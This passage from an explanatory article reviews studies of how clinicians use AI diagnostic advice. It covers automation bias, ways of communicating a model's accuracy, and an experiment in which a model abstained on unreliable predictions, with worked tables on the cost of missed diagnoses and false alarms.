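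*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which compares a separate experiment with the radiologists' data, again finds that people give AI advice too little weight. Its estimates suggest that people give the advice more weight when they believe the AI is more accurate. Even so, the evidence is not encouraging for hospitals that hope to get better results by telling their doctors how accurate the software is.

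### Overall accuracy or accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Participants made better decisions when they saw how it had performed on similar earlier cases, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, though they did not report understanding the system any better.

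The article includes lessons for physicians, but in its abstract the people in the experiment are described only as "participants" and the result is described as an illustration. The result is therefore not evidence about how doctors behave, though the idea is a promising one to test on them.

Showing doctors the software's accuracy on similar cases might help them notice where it is less reliable. Suppose software is right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on X-rays from portable machines. The overall figure gives a doctor no reason to look harder at a portable X-ray, and the software's stated confidence may not either, but its accuracy on similar cases would. This is a kind of calibration check on a small group, so the estimate is imprecise. If the software was right in 18 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

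Showing a probability for each answer may also help people notice errors, but the evidence is weak and comes from outside medicine. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of a set of visual puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI help. Nearly all of the gain came from seeing the AI's answer. People who also saw its probabilities rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation. They also agreed with correct answers less often, at 75.8% compared with 84.2%. None of the differences between kinds of help was statistically significant.

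### When the model abstains

If clinicians can't reliably tell good advice from bad, a developer could have the model abstain when its advice is most likely to be wrong. Most calculations of how well this would work assume that clinicians who learn that the model has abstained decide exactly as they would without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) with 259 clinicians from nine American states. About a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and nearly all the rest were physicians.

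Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to work out why hospital patients couldn't get enough oxygen. Each patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of the three, or none. The researchers wrote up 45 real cases, each with a history, examination, blood results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses. The clinicians rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 and decided whether to treat it.

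Every clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions and 134 to see only some. For the second group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the predictions that the researchers had classed as unreliable. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

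The model made 135 predictions, one for each condition in each patient. The researchers picked out 28 that were mostly wrong, with an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 averaged 91%. The table gives the results for the 28 inaccurate predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, all clinicians | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct diagnoses, physicians | 65% | 59% | 63% |
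| Correct diagnoses, assistants and nurse practitioners | 72% | 51% | 66% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False alarms, among patients without it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by ten percentage points, an example of automation bias. Accuracy fell much more among physician assistants and nurse practitioners than among physicians, although the study was too small to test that difference. The pattern is consistent with interviews in *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), in which some clinicians worried that junior colleagues would lack the confidence to overrule an AI.

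The clinicians also made too little use of good advice. On the 107 mostly correct predictions, they were right 80% of the time alone and 85% with the model, which was right 91% of the time. They therefore closed about 45% of the gap between their accuracy and the model's. When the model was mostly wrong, their accuracy fell about 18% of the way towards its 10%. They could partly distinguish good advice from bad, but they still followed some bad advice and missed some of the benefit of good advice. Automation bias and the neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found can therefore occur in the same people.

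### Why nearly equal accuracy can still be a loss

Hiding the bad predictions brought accuracy back to 64%, not significantly different from the 66% without AI. But when the model abstained, the clinicians raised fewer false alarms and missed more disease. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18%.

Suppose clinicians make 200 such judgements, and the patient has the condition in half of them. The last column of the next table counts each missed diagnosis as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier worked example.

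| | Missed diagnoses | False alarms | Total errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 39 | 27 | 66 | 807 |
| Wrong advice shown | 44 | 43 | 87 | 923 |
| Model abstains | 46 | 21 | 67 | 941 |

Abstention adds only one error in total, but it raises the decision cost by 17% because seven more missed diagnoses far outweigh six fewer false alarms. With this weighting, abstaining is no better than showing the wrong advice. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think abstention had solved the problem.

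The result also depends on how common the disease is. If only 100 of 1,000 patients had the condition and the error rates stayed the same, abstention would lead to seven more missed diagnoses and 54 fewer false alarms than no AI. It would be worse overall only if a missed diagnosis were at least eight times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed diagnosis were 20 times as bad, abstention would do more harm than no AI if more than about 4% of patients had the condition.

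The increase in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant, so it might be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms compared with no AI, which was a statistically significant increase. A drop in unneeded treatments did not offset this, as they went from 38% to 40%.

Even so, clinicians who saw only the selected predictions were more accurate overall than those without AI, at roughly 81% correct over all 135 conditions compared with 77%. On the 107 conditions where the model gave a prediction, they were right 86% of the time, compared with 80% without AI. A hospital has to weigh this benefit against the harm to patients whose predictions the model withholds.

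The change in clinicians' behaviour would have little effect on which patients a clinic should defer. In the earlier example, a specialist with a 10% error rate was worth consulting for risks between 1.7% and 24%. If the specialist's errors changed in the same proportions as in this experiment, the range would be about 1.6% to 22%. Deferred patients would still do worse than the calculation predicts, so a clinic relying on it would overestimate the benefit of deferral.

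### Why clinicians missed more, and how far the result applies

Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some clinicians may have taken an abstention to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though the study had checked their understanding. The model also usually gave a score for the patient's other possible conditions, which may have drawn attention to those. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), so they may have reasoned about them differently.

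If the scores for other conditions caused the problem, it may not arise when the software answers a single question, such as whether a mole needs a dermatologist. In an earlier experiment on spotting animals in photographs, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, people saw either the model's whole answer or nothing, and abstention did reduce the harm from wrong advice. But that result may not carry over to medical diagnosis, where a GP might not read "the model defers to you" as neutral.

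The clinicians knew they were judging written cases in an online survey. With a real patient, they might have examined the person again, ordered another test or asked a colleague. They also always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison between judgments made with and without AI. The comparison between wrong advice and abstention is more reliable because the researchers assigned those groups at random.

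The researchers showed clinicians a rescaled score instead of a disease probability. A score of 50 always marked the cut-off for a positive prediction. The researchers set the cut-offs so that the model would flag each condition as often as it occurred in their other patients: 31% for pneumonia, 22% for heart failure and 8% for COPD. The experiment therefore can't show how clinicians would use a calibrated risk alongside an abstention message.

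The study differs most from a working system in that the researchers chose the abstentions by hand, knowing the right answers. Only about a tenth of the predictions they withheld were correct. A real model has to abstain based on its own uncertainty, and an uncertain answer to a yes-or-no question is often right, so abstaining would also withhold useful advice. Clinicians would still see the errors the model made with high confidence, and wrong advice cut accuracy from 66% to 56%.
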